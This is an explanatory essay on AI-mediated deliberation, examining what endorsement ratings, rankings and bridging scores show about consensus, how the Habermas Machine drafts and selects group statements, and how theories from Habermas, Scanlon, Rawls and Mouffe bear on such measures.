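# Optimizing for the appearance of consensus in AI-mediated deliberation

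## What is being measured when an AI system reports agreement?

Deliberation is the process in which people exchange reasons before making a decision together, and may change their minds as they do. Political theorists distinguish it from adding up preferences, as in a poll, where participants don't have to listen to each other. Its best-known organised form is the citizens' assembly, a small but representative group of residents, drawn by lot, who discuss a controversial issue. France, Canada and Iceland have all used such assemblies for national policy. They are expensive and remain small; Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, put the typical size at 50 to 200 people.

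A mediator is a third party who helps a divided group find something its members can accept. Some mediators meet with everyone together, while a caucus mediator meets each person privately and then makes a proposal to all of them. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the best-known AI mediator, follows the caucus model. Participants write down their opinions in private, and a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text) drafts a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can jointly endorse.

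*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of the Habermas Machine and includes a statement chosen at random from those on divisive questions with three opinions. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant said yes, because of pollution, fuel efficiency and road deaths. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the current limits were mainly fine. The model's draft declares current limits appropriate, asks for stricter enforcement near schools and similar places, and adds that people need more education about the effects of driving too fast, including on fuel use and pollution. The draft is reasonable, but it leaves out two participants' wish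 for some lower limit and uses several of their reasons to support something else.

Drafting is only one of the jobs AI does in deliberation. Language models also summarize thousands of comments. Ranking systems pick which human-written contributions other people see. On Polis and Remesh, two online platforms, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software sorts the voters into opinion groups and highlights the statements that unite or divide them. AI can also facilitate the conversation by automating turn-taking, suggesting questions, or offering a politer wording before somebody posts. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a count of eleven possible uses over the life of a citizens' assembly alone.

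Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have already written from AI that generates the consensus text. They think generating the text risks replacing the deliberation it should support. Because nobody in the group wrote the generated statement, the main evidence that it represents the group is how its members respond to it.

### Four families of measure

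The simplest measure is the endorsement rating, where participants say on a fixed scale how far they agree with a statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked participants "do you personally agree with this statement?" and offered seven answers from "strongly disagree" through "neutral" to "strongly agree". They asked separately about the quality of the argument, which is sensible, since a participant can think a statement is well argued and still disagree with it. Even so, the meaning of an "agree" is not entirely clear. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may endorse a statement because they take it for the outcome of a fair process, and not because it matches their own view.

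With rankings and pairwise preferences, people compare statements instead of grading them. This avoids the doubtful assumption behind averages that one person's 6 means the same as another's. But a comparison has no zero point, so the top-ranked statement out of four may be the one that everybody dislikes least. Comparisons are also easy to misreport. In the Habermas Machine trials, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports this as more than 56% of participants preferring AI statements. The original figure is a share of choices, and the same person can prefer the AI's statement on one question and the mediator's on the next.

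Before-and-after measures track opinion on the underlying issue rather than on the group statement. Participants rate a position such as "Taxes are too high" before the deliberation and again afterwards. Tessler and colleagues condense the answers into what can be called a group agreement index, which is the share of the group on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side, in percentage points. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, the index is 60. An evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous one 100. The index ignores how strongly anyone feels and whether the majority agrees or disagrees. It also rises equally whether people in the minority switch sides because they heard a good argument or because they got tired of arguing. A group that stays split on taxes, and so scores low on the index, may still endorse a statement that describes the split fairly.

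The remaining family of measures covers approval across opposed groups. To score well, an item has to be liked by people who usually disagree with each other. Ranking by this standard is called bridging-based ranking. Its largest use is Community Notes, the feature with which users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to posts that may mislead. X displays a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes the same kind of rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, where publication "does not rely on majority rule". Meta infers who disagrees with whom purely from contributors' past ratings of notes. "Opposed" therefore means opposed in rating habits, which may or may not match divisions by party, religion or any other social divide.

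None of these families measures how good the deliberation was. Enríquez and colleagues list several instruments that do, including indices of discourse quality and tests of what participants have learned. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that critics of AI mediation often complain that endorsement alone is too weak a standard, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them.

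### Five people, two statements

The choice of measure can decide which statement wins. Suppose five people rate two statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 6, 6, 6, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 |
| Average | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Lowest rating | 2 | 4 |
| People in favour (5 or higher) | 3 | 2 |
| People opposed (3 or lower) | 2 | 0 |
| People who rate it above the other | 3 | 2 |

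The two statements have the same average rating. A would win a vote by three to two no matter which of the five people gave which ratings, because anyone who gave A a 6 gave B at most a 5, and anyone who gave A a 2 gave B at least a 4. Someone who cares about the least satisfied member would choose B.

Bakker and colleagues handled this choice with a family of formulas from welfare economics, in which a single parameter sets how heavily unequal ratings count against a statement. At zero the formula gives the ordinary average, and A and B tie. At one it gives the geometric mean (multiply the five ratings and take the fifth root), which is about 3.87 for A and 4.37 for B. As the parameter grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts, and B leads by 4 to 2. Any setting above zero puts B ahead. The setting may matter less in practice than this example suggests. When Bakker and colleagues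 tried different settings on real participants, they found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest rating, perhaps because real candidate statements seldom differ as much as A and B.

Approval across opposed groups can't be judged without knowing which camp each rater belongs to. If the two people who dislike A form a camp of their own, A clearly fails this test. B might pass if each camp gave it one of its 5s. If both 5s came from the larger camp, the smaller camp is neutral, and whether neutrality counts as approval is debatable.

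B isn't obviously the better statement either. Nobody opposes it, but nobody wants it very much. It may be a hard-won compromise, or it may contain too little for anyone to object to, and five ratings between 4 and 5 are consistent with both explanations.

### Where such scores already decide something

X shows a note on a post only if the note's score reflects approval across viewpoints. Meta now applies the same rule on its platforms in the United States, where it has ended its third-party fact-checking programme. As of September 2026, Meta was also beginning to test the feature in sixteen Latin American countries.

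In public consultations, a score can shape what the public is said to have concluded. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, governments, academics and independent media around the world have used Polis to find out what large groups think. When organisers report the points of consensus, they are largely reporting which statements scored above a cutoff. Enríquez and colleagues describe a further step in 2023 work by Konya and colleagues, which turned responses with support across divides into policy guidelines, using a language model for part of the processing.

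Anthropic has also used agreement scores to choose principles for training an AI model. In 2023 it invited about 1,000 members of the American public to help pick rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes, and the software identified two opinion groups. Anthropic kept the statements that met a consensus threshold in both groups and produced a "constitution" of 75 principles for an experimental model. It left out statements that one group loved and the other disliked, whatever their merits. Anthropic has since written a new constitution for Claude, which it treats as the final authority on how the model should behave, so it matters how statements are chosen for such documents.

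For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found that respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and it made changes based on the disagreements. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in public feedback mechanisms of this sort.

### Proxies and the Goodhart effect

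A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. For example, a phone company wants its support staff to solve customers' problems, which is hard to measure, but it notices that the best staff finish their calls quickly. Call length is then a decent proxy. If the company starts paying a bonus for short calls, average call length falls, partly because staff give better answers and partly because they transfer awkward customers or hang up on them. The manager can no longer tell from the average alone how much of the drop comes from better answers. This is the Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The link between a proxy and its target weakens when somebody optimizes the proxy, though it doesn't necessarily break. How much it weakens depends on how strong the link was at the start and how hard people optimize the proxy.

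AI mediation uses one proxy to predict another. Bakker and colleagues had their system write sixteen candidate statements, predict how much each participant would agree with each one, and keep the candidate with the best predicted total. They call the predicted score a proxy for how likely a person is to agree. The agreement rating is itself a proxy for acceptability, here meaning whether the people concerned could accept the statement once they know its consequences and the objections to it. A survey that merely records ratings does little to make the two diverge, but a system that searches many drafts for the highest expected rating risks, every time it runs, choosing a statement that rates well without being acceptable. Tessler and colleagues say they designed the Habermas Machine to maximize group approval ratings.

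Such a search might favour vague wording over statements people can really accept. Few people will object to educating drivers about speed, and the phrase commits nobody to a budget or a law. The search might also lose minority objections. The speed-limit statement left out even a wish that two of the three participants shared. People also suspect these systems of writing summaries that please the majority, since under most ways of counting the majority supplies most of the approval. This is a separate failure from losing an objection, because a text can lean towards the majority and still report the objection faithfully, or sit midway between two camps and leave out the one argument that the smaller camp cared about.

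Each of these hypotheses needs testing, because the evidence so far is mixed. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected more ambiguous statements to attract broader support but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Enríquez and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues in which language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views. Yet Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would warrant. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who include some of the system's developers, warn that scaling up the procedure to larger groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", even though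 the statements in the original trials, with groups of about five, were informative.

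## What is agreement supposed to be evidence of?

Jürgen Habermas, T. M. Scanlon and John Rawls each treat some form of agreement as a sign that a rule or institution is legitimate. They mean different forms of agreement, and a high endorsement rating is much better evidence for some than for others. Acceptability concerns what people could accept, while a rating records what they did accept on one occasion, with whatever information they had.

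### Habermas: agreement reached by argument

Under Habermas's (1998) discourse principle, or (D), a norm can claim validity only if "all those concerned" could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse, which is an argument about whether the norm is right. I-CONnect's *Habermas the last towering philosopher and public intellectual of our era*, an obituary on a constitutional-law blog, lists the conditions for such an argument. The argument must be public and inclusive, everyone must be sincere and have equal rights to speak, and nobody may use force.

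"All those concerned" covers far more people than the participants in any trial. Five residents may all endorse a statement on speed limits without speaking for the lorry drivers who pass through. The word "could" also means that (D) is about the agreement people would reach by arguing under good conditions. An actual agreement is at most evidence that such an agreement is possible, and an actual disagreement doesn't prove that it isn't.

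Habermas developed (D) as an alternative to Kant's method, in which each person tests a norm alone by imagining himself in everyone else's position. He thinks this method works only among people whose lives and interests are fairly similar, and that otherwise everyone has to test the norm, as a general practice, from their own perspective. Under his companion principle, (U), a norm passes this test only if everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that would foreseeably follow if people generally observed it.

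An endorsement rating captures part of what agreement is supposed to be evidence of, because it comes from the person concerned rather than from a guess about their view. (The Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts by predicting how participants would rank them, but the participants then judge the result themselves.) Ratings given in private are also fairly free from pressure. The machine's developers report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular viewpoint. This is based on self-report, but the same probably couldn't be said of many public meetings.

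People may agree with a proposal without knowing its consequences. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes an example system card, a standard description of a tool and its limits, for the Habermas Machine. According to the card, the machine does not inform participants and looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Their ratings don't show whether they are informed. Someone who gives "stricter enforcement near schools" a 6 may not know what it would cost or which other police work it would displace.

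Ratings also leave out reasons, which Habermas's strictest account of consensus requires people to share. Jezierska (2019), in *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus*, quotes a passage in which he allows people to accept a negotiated compromise for different reasons, but says a consensus reached by argument must rest on "identical reasons able to convince the parties in the same way". One resident might endorse enforcement near schools because she worries about children, and another because it leaves the motorway limit alone. By this standard they have a compromise at best. Jezierska considers the standard undesirable, because a group whose members all support the same claims for the same reasons is close to groupthink. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise defends "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.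 If Jezierska and Sunstein are right, a group doesn't always need the reasons that ratings leave out.

Habermas's view of the single objector is harder to dismiss. Jezierska stresses that in his theory every consensus depends on each participant's freedom to say no. Averaging ratings does not allow for such a refusal. In the earlier example of five people and two statements, the two members who gave Statement A a 2 only lowered its average to 4.4.

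However, (D) is too demanding a test for most of what these systems produce. Habermas separates moral questions, about what is right for everybody, from ethical-political questions, about how a particular community wants to live, and he doesn't expect everyone to agree on the second kind. Jezierska points out that bargaining, compromise and voting all have a legitimate place in his account of politics. On that account, a town that argues about its speed limits and then votes 60 to 40 has not failed.

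### Scanlon: objections nobody can answer

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". Information and freedom from pressure are therefore part of his test.

In an earlier essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon explained why it matters to ask what people could reject rather than what they could accept. Self-sacrificing people may reasonably accept a principle that puts a heavy burden on them, even though they could just as reasonably refuse it. Suppose a woman who lives on a fast, dangerous road gives "current limits are appropriate" a 5 because she doesn't like to make a fuss. The rating correctly records that she accepts the statement, but it doesn't show that she had no good objection.

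A low rating can mislead too. A man who gives a lower speed limit a 1 because he enjoys driving fast has rejected it, but probably not reasonably if the limit would save lives. Finding out would require comparing his reason with the reasons of the people whom the higher limit endangers, which a scale from 1 to 7 can't do. The Habermas Machine also collects written critiques of its first draft, and these are much closer to what Scanlon needs than the ratings are. But a good rating for the revised draft doesn't show whether the revision answered the critiques or their writers gave up.

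Scanlon also compares objections person by person, without adding them up. In one of his examples, electrical equipment has fallen on a technician named Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him at once means interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's objection to the interruption compares with Jones's objection to being left in pain. An average rating would favor the viewers if the audience were large enough. A rule based only on the lowest rating would favor Jones, but it would also favor the man who likes driving fast, because it depends on how low the rating is and not on how good the objection is.

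*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a formal guarantee between these extremes, and argues that a system like the Habermas Machine should build it into its voting. The guarantee is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin defined in the early 1980s. It gives every coalition blocking power in proportion to its size. A coalition that makes up a fraction *p* of the group can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than a share 1 − *p* of all possible statements. In a group of five, a lone objector (*p* = 0.2) can therefore block a statement only if she prefers more than 80% of the possible statements to it. Two objectors can block it together if they both prefer the same set of more than 60%.

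Enthusiasm from the rest of the group can't override such a block, which is an improvement on averaging. But the objector's power still depends on how low she ranks the statement, so the proportional veto core, unlike Scanlon's test, protects someone with a bad reason just as well as someone with a good one. That may be the right choice for a voting rule, because the alternative is to let whoever runs the system judge people's reasons.

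### Rawls: terms people would keep if they were stronger

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asks how people with deeply different religions and philosophies can support the same political principles, and he contrasts two ways. In a modus vivendi, as in a treaty between rival states, each side keeps to the terms because breaking them would currently harm its own interests. His example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when both sides thought the ruler should uphold the true religion, and either would have dropped toleration if it had become dominant. In an overlapping consensus, people support the terms as morally right, each for reasons found in their own outlook, and would go on supporting them if their own side grew stronger.

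Rawls therefore doesn't require people to agree for identical reasons. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes his aim as principles that people can justify from diverse moral and philosophical perspectives, without the absolute rational consensus that a stricter theory would require. The two residents who want enforcement near schools for different reasons fail Habermas's strictest standard but may well meet this one, depending on what kind of reasons they have. If the second resident supports enforcement only because he expects to lose a vote on the motorway limit, he has accepted a truce, which doesn't meet Rawls's standard.

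A rating of 6 is consistent with either kind of agreement. The two differ in what each person would do if the balance of power changed, but people answer a survey under the existing balance. Researchers could ask them directly, or wait to see what they do if the balance changes. Experiments, however, usually involve no balance of power at all. Participants who discuss privatising the National Health Service for a study know that nobody will privatise it because of what they write, so they have little reason to bargain and little to lose by being agreeable. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of either kind of agreement.

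### Positions that do without consensus

Chantal Mouffe thinks people who seek consensus misunderstand democracy. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* summarises her 1999 argument as the view that conflicts between interests, values and ways of living are at the core of democracy, and that people should embrace these conflicts respectfully instead of trying to reduce them. This position is called agonism. For Mouffe, politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but don't question each other's right to defend them. She also holds that every consensus excludes somebody and reflects who has power at the time. If that is true, anyone reading a group statement with uniformly high ratings should ask who or what the group left out.

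Ratings can still be useful to an agonist, since a sharp split in them is informative, but nobody who shares Mouffe's view would choose a statement because it scores highest. An obvious problem with her position is that some things have to be decided. A council has to set a speed limit, for example, and even adversaries who respect each other need a procedure for that. Jezierska proposes making understanding the goal of deliberation, treating consensus as one possible outcome alongside disagreement, and then voting.

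John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose a middle position, meta-consensus, which is agreement about the terms of a dispute. They distinguish normative meta-consensus, which is agreement on which values are legitimate, epistemic meta-consensus, which is agreement on which beliefs and reasons are credible and relevant to the decision, and preference meta-consensus, which is agreement on which options are acceptable to consider. Two neighbours can have all three and still want different speed limits. They might both accept that safety and travel time matter, that speed affects how many people die, and that the choice is between 20 and 30 mph, while one cares more about safety and the other about travel time.

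Neighbours like these would give "the limit should be 20 mph" opposite ratings, which would count as a failure on any measure based on endorsement, yet most people would think the neighbours had deliberated well. Conversely, people who consider each other's values contemptible might all endorse a sentence about educating drivers. Endorsement of a statement and meta-consensus can each occur without the other, so a researcher who wants to know about meta-consensus has to ask about values, beliefs and options separately.

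### The case against the Habermas Machine

Critics have used these theories to question what the Habermas Machine produces, and some began with its name. Tessler and colleagues say they chose it because Habermas held that rational people would come to agree "in the public sphere" if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), a post on a blog about Habermas and Rawls, replies that this claim appears neither in the book they cite nor in any of his other works. Habermas expects many political conflicts to end in compromise or a majority vote. He locates political agreement in institutions such as parliaments and sees the public sphere as a place of continuous dissent. In the closest passage the post finds, he writes that people who argue at all must assume that agreement is possible in principle, "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly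 enough and continued long enough".

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a similar point from Habermas's recent work, which calls consensus "unattainable". On this reading, participants needn't reach agreement, but they must be open to it, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions. Jezierska is less favourable to Habermas. She finds that his theory makes consensus the built-in aim of communication, and that he changed his mind about whether people could ever achieve it. The developers' sentence therefore poorly summarises a view that does lean strongly towards consensus. Under either reading, a high rating after a short exercise doesn't show that people have met Habermas's conditions.

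Palomo Hernández's more important objections are about the design:

- **Preferences.** The machine takes people's preferences as inputs and looks for the text that satisfies them best. Deliberation should give people room to work out what their preferences ought to be.
- **Isolation.** Participants act on only four occasions, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. They never have to defend a position to somebody who rejects it.
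- **Compulsory agreement.** The process can't end with the finding that people's positions are irreconcilable.
- **Agenda.** In the experiments a language model generated the questions from examples that the developers had written, and the developers removed those they thought likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. Democratic participants should be able to contest the agenda and the procedure itself.

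The objection about the agenda is the easiest to answer, and Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could use the tool on its own questions. The objection about preferences is partly right. He calls the designers' idea of fairness utilitarian, which fits the 2022 forerunner better than the Habermas Machine, whose voting rule counts rankings rather than adding up satisfaction. Groups were also less divided after the process than before, so participants did change their minds. He can reply that reflecting privately on a machine's draft is different from having to answer another person's argument, and that seems correct. Neither side has settled the empirical question of whether this difference leads to worse decisions.

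The machine always returns a statement, because a ranked vote always has a winner (ties aside). Participants can still all answer "strongly disagree" when they rate that statement, so "compulsory agreement" overstates the problem. But because the procedure has no outcome labelled "no agreement", anyone who reports the winning statement without its ratings will make a failed deliberation look successful.

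Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy and ethics of technology, focuses on what people owe each other during a deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he imagines participants in separate pods who talk only to the machine, and argues that this shouldn't be called deliberation. He thinks people come to understand one another's values through disagreements and emotional reactions. He notes that Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, didn't measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed, so it may foster democratic engagement or may only create "the illusion of consensus". There is some evidence for the first possibility, since participants frequently reported in surveys after the sessions that they had learned about other viewpoints. But people can learn what their opponents think without trusting or respecting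 them, and Tessler and colleagues themselves list trust, empathy and reciprocity among the things that private mediation may lack.

Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think a neutral machine wrote it. If so, a rating of 6 might partly reflect their view of the author. This would be easy to test by showing people the same text labelled as written by a human or by a machine.

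Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with the nature of the agreement an automatic consensus generator would produce, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it implies. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy as communicators, which requires that they can contest how a system represents them. It also attributes to Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, the broader criticism that such tools replace political agency with optimized text. Whether that criticism is right depends on how institutions use the text, and a rating could neither support nor refute it.

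### Can people endorse a record of their disagreement?

Some of the machine's developers have described its purpose in a way that answers several of these objections. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, which uses it for propositions that people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement can declare shared values, or it can set the agenda for a later discussion by taking the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Participants may also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with it. The statements are only proposals, which people can revise or reject.

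Everybody can endorse a statement that their positions are irreconcilable, which answers the charge of compulsory agreement. This also makes the machine more attractive to somebody who shares Mouffe's concerns, since a clear account of a conflict is useful to adversaries.

An agreement rating can measure whether participants think a statement describes the group accurately, rather than whether they agree on the issue. Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the winning statement says that three of them want to keep it at 18, two want to lower it, and neither side has persuaded the other. All five might strongly agree with the statement because it is accurate, without agreeing on the voting age. Their ratings would be identical to those for a unanimous endorsement of votes at 16. The question in the trials, "do you personally agree with this statement?", doesn't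 distinguish between the two cases.

Judgements of accuracy also need different treatment from votes on a proposal. A participant who has read only her own opinion can check whether the statement reports her fairly, but she has to take the rest on trust. If she says it misreports her, that is close to decisive, because she is the authority on what she thinks. Four ratings of 7 from other participants don't outweigh her 2. But if four people support a proposal to change the voting age and one opposes it, that is a large majority, and many people would be happy to act on it. So a statement may clearly fail as a record of participants' opinions even if its average rating, or its win in a ranked vote, would be good enough for a proposal.

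The disagreement is probably not settled, either. In the trials, a round of the procedure took about fifteen minutes per question, and participants didn't argue with each other directly. Habermas required the argument to be open enough and long enough. A split that remains after fifteen minutes of private writing may reflect a deep conflict of values, or it may remain because nobody has tried to resolve it yet.

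Dryzek and Niemeyer use "meta-consensus" to mean agreement on which values, beliefs and options are legitimate. A record of disagreement doesn't amount to that, because both sides could endorse "we disagree about the voting age" while each believes the other's reasons are absurd. The developers use the word to mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair. That kind of acceptance is valuable in its own right, and elections depend on it. But it applies to any statement the process produces, so it can't be a reason to prefer one statement to another.

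The "fair record" reply therefore defends the Habermas Machine as a way of describing where a group stands, but it weakens the ratings as evidence that the group could accept a policy. The developers could avoid most of this problem by adding two questions to those about agreement and the quality of the argument: whether a statement fairly reports the participant's own view, and whether she could live with a decision based on it.

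## How does the Habermas Machine write a group statement, and what did its trials find?

Google DeepMind researchers described the Habermas Machine in 2024 and its forerunner in 2022. Both are now early work, because they run on versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and other researchers have since proposed quite different designs. But debate about AI mediation still focuses mostly on the Habermas Machine. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, calls it the de facto example of AI that improves group discussions.

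### The 2022 forerunner

Bakker and colleagues wanted a model that could write a statement for a specific small group. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, and gave them questions about British politics. Each participant first rated a position statement, which is the question reworded as a declaration ("The government should increase taxes on the rich"). Participants then wrote their own opinions and rated several machine-written statements for agreement and quality. They rated every statement twice so the researchers could check how consistent each person's ratings were.

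The system had two parts. A generative model read the question and the opinions and wrote sixteen candidate statements. The researchers had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on earlier statements that participants rated as high quality. They deliberately ignored the agreement ratings at this stage, because they wanted the candidates to take a variety of stances. A reward model then read one person's opinion alongside one candidate and predicted how much that person would agree. To choose among the sixteen, the system combined the predictions for all members with a welfare function:

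W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the *n* members, and α sets how heavily inequality between them counts. The earlier example of five people and two statements used rules from this family. As α increases, the rule changes from the average (the utilitarian rule) to the geometric mean and finally to the lowest score alone. Bakker and colleagues call a rule based on the lowest score Rawlsian, after Rawls's argument that society should be arranged to suit its worst-off members as well as possible. This argument is separate from his idea of an overlapping consensus.

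The main version used the utilitarian rule. Its statements beat those of Chinchilla with prompting alone in more than 70% of comparisons. Participants also preferred its statements to their favorite opinion from another group member 65% of the time, although this is a weak comparison because nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. In about half of the rounds, at least one member disagreed with the others about the position statement. In 40.8% of these divided rounds, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. This is impressive, but a qualified paragraph is easier to "somewhat agree" with than a blunt statement about taxes. Each group also rated more than one candidate, so the model had several chances.

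A system could also get good ratings by writing pleasant paragraphs that would suit any group. Bakker and colleagues checked for this by silently leaving one or two participants' opinions out of the input. On a seven-point scale, the excluded participants rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower than the included participants did. Ratings of quality barely differed. The difference in agreement shows that the statements did depend on what members had written, but it is fairly small, partly because other members had often made similar points. A rating is therefore not a very sensitive way to find out whether the system used a particular person's opinion.

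The choice of welfare function made little difference. Bakker and colleagues generated statements under the utilitarian rule, the Rawlsian rule and the geometric mean. Contrary to their expectation, no rule's statements scored best by that rule's own standard. In the only comparison they could distinguish from chance, the utilitarian statements did better than the Rawlsian ones for the least satisfied member, whom the Rawlsian rule is meant to favour. They suggest that choosing for the average already helps the strongest dissenters, so the rules end up rewarding much the same statements. Prediction error may also matter. The Rawlsian rule relies only on the lowest prediction, so one bad prediction can decide the outcome, whereas it would have less effect on an average over five people.

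### One round, step by step

The Habermas Machine keeps the two models and replaces the welfare function with an election. In the 2024 trials a round went as follows.

1. The participants, usually five, read a question such as "Should voting be compulsory?" and rate a position statement on it. Each then privately writes an opinion of three to ten sentences.
2. The generative model reads the question and all the opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements. The size of the batch is adjustable. Tessler and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, give 32 as an example, and according to *Habermas Machine* the trials used 16.
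3. The personalized reward model takes one participant's opinion at a time and scores every candidate for that participant. The system converts the scores into a predicted ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process until it has four statements to show.
5. The participants rank the four statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner from these real rankings.
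6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and runs its simulated elections again. The participants rank the revised statements.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised winner, and rate the position statement a second time.

The Habermas Machine generates 16 drafts for each of four options, or 64 in total. Simulated elections choose one draft for each option, and participants never see the other 60. Participants then vote among the four remaining statements in a real election.

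So a lot depends on the reward model. It learned from participants who had each ranked four statements. The developers split every ranking into pairs (this person preferred statement *s* to statement *t*) and fitted what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each statement a score *r* for each person and assumes that

probability of preferring *s* to *t* = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_s − r_t)).

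With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a one-point lead it is about 73%. The model has only a few sentences of a person's opinion from which to predict how they would rank sixteen paragraphs on a topic such as compulsory voting. If it predicts less accurately for people who struggle to put their views into words, or who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will misrepresent them even if the voting rule is fair. Tessler and colleagues raise this problem in their 2026 paper and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

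### The Schulze method

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins. The difficult case is a cycle, in which every statement loses to another. Suppose seven people rank statements X, Y and Z. Three rank X first, then Y, then Z. Two rank them Y, Z, X, and the other two rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by five to two, Y beats Z by five to two, and Z beats X by four to three.

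The method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, where a chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. X beats Y directly with five votes. Y's only chain to X goes through Z and includes Z's four-vote victory over X, so its strength is four, and X ranks above Y. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of five, against four for Z's direct victory over X, so X also ranks above Z and wins the election.

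The developers chose this method partly because it resists strategic voting and partly because near-copies of a statement have little effect on each other's chances of winning. The second property is useful when one language model writes all the candidates. If each person voted only for a favourite, six slightly different versions of a popular compromise could split its support and let a less popular statement win.

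Like any ranking rule, the Schulze method doesn't take into account how strongly people feel. With only two candidates it is ordinary majority rule, so Statement A would win in the earlier example, while B would win under the forerunner's Rawlsian welfare function. The voting rule is a separate component, so a designer could replace it, and Tessler and colleagues point out that a different rule could deliberately amplify minorities.

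### Newer models and later systems

DeepMind's reward model is small, with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) compared with 70 billion for the generative model. The developers compared it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a state-of-the-art model, which they prompted without fine-tuning. Gemini predicted participants' rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small model. Training on participants' preferences evidently mattered more than size. This may no longer hold for the models of 2026, since Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024.

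In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues point to "Supernotes", a 2025 project by De and colleagues that applies a similar idea to Community Notes. They also propose a way to scale the process to larger groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then look for common ground among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The proposal would need testing, because the 2024 trials used groups of up to five.

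*Habermolt* (2026) makes a different criticism. It accepts that AI mediators can synthesize far more opinions than a human could, but points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save people time, but the evidence that anyone accepts the result would then come from the representatives, unless somebody asks the people themselves.

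### What made people endorse the statements?

The developers ran an ablation, removing parts of the machine to find out what each contributed. They compared the full machine with three reduced versions: one without the simulated election, one that kept the election but used the generative model without fine-tuning, and one with neither the election nor fine-tuning. The simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

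In the forerunner's analysis of individual ratings, by contrast, fine-tuning improved ratings much more than selection by the reward model did (regression coefficients of 0.40 and 0.12), although the two were closer on unfamiliar topics (0.35 and 0.26). The Habermas Machine had a new reward model and a new way of combining its predictions, and either could explain the difference.

The ablation result means that much of the machine's success came from picking, out of many drafts, the one people would probably like best, which is what its developers built it to do. A high rating is therefore partly a product of this search, and the ablation doesn't show whether the winning draft was more acceptable or only more appealing.

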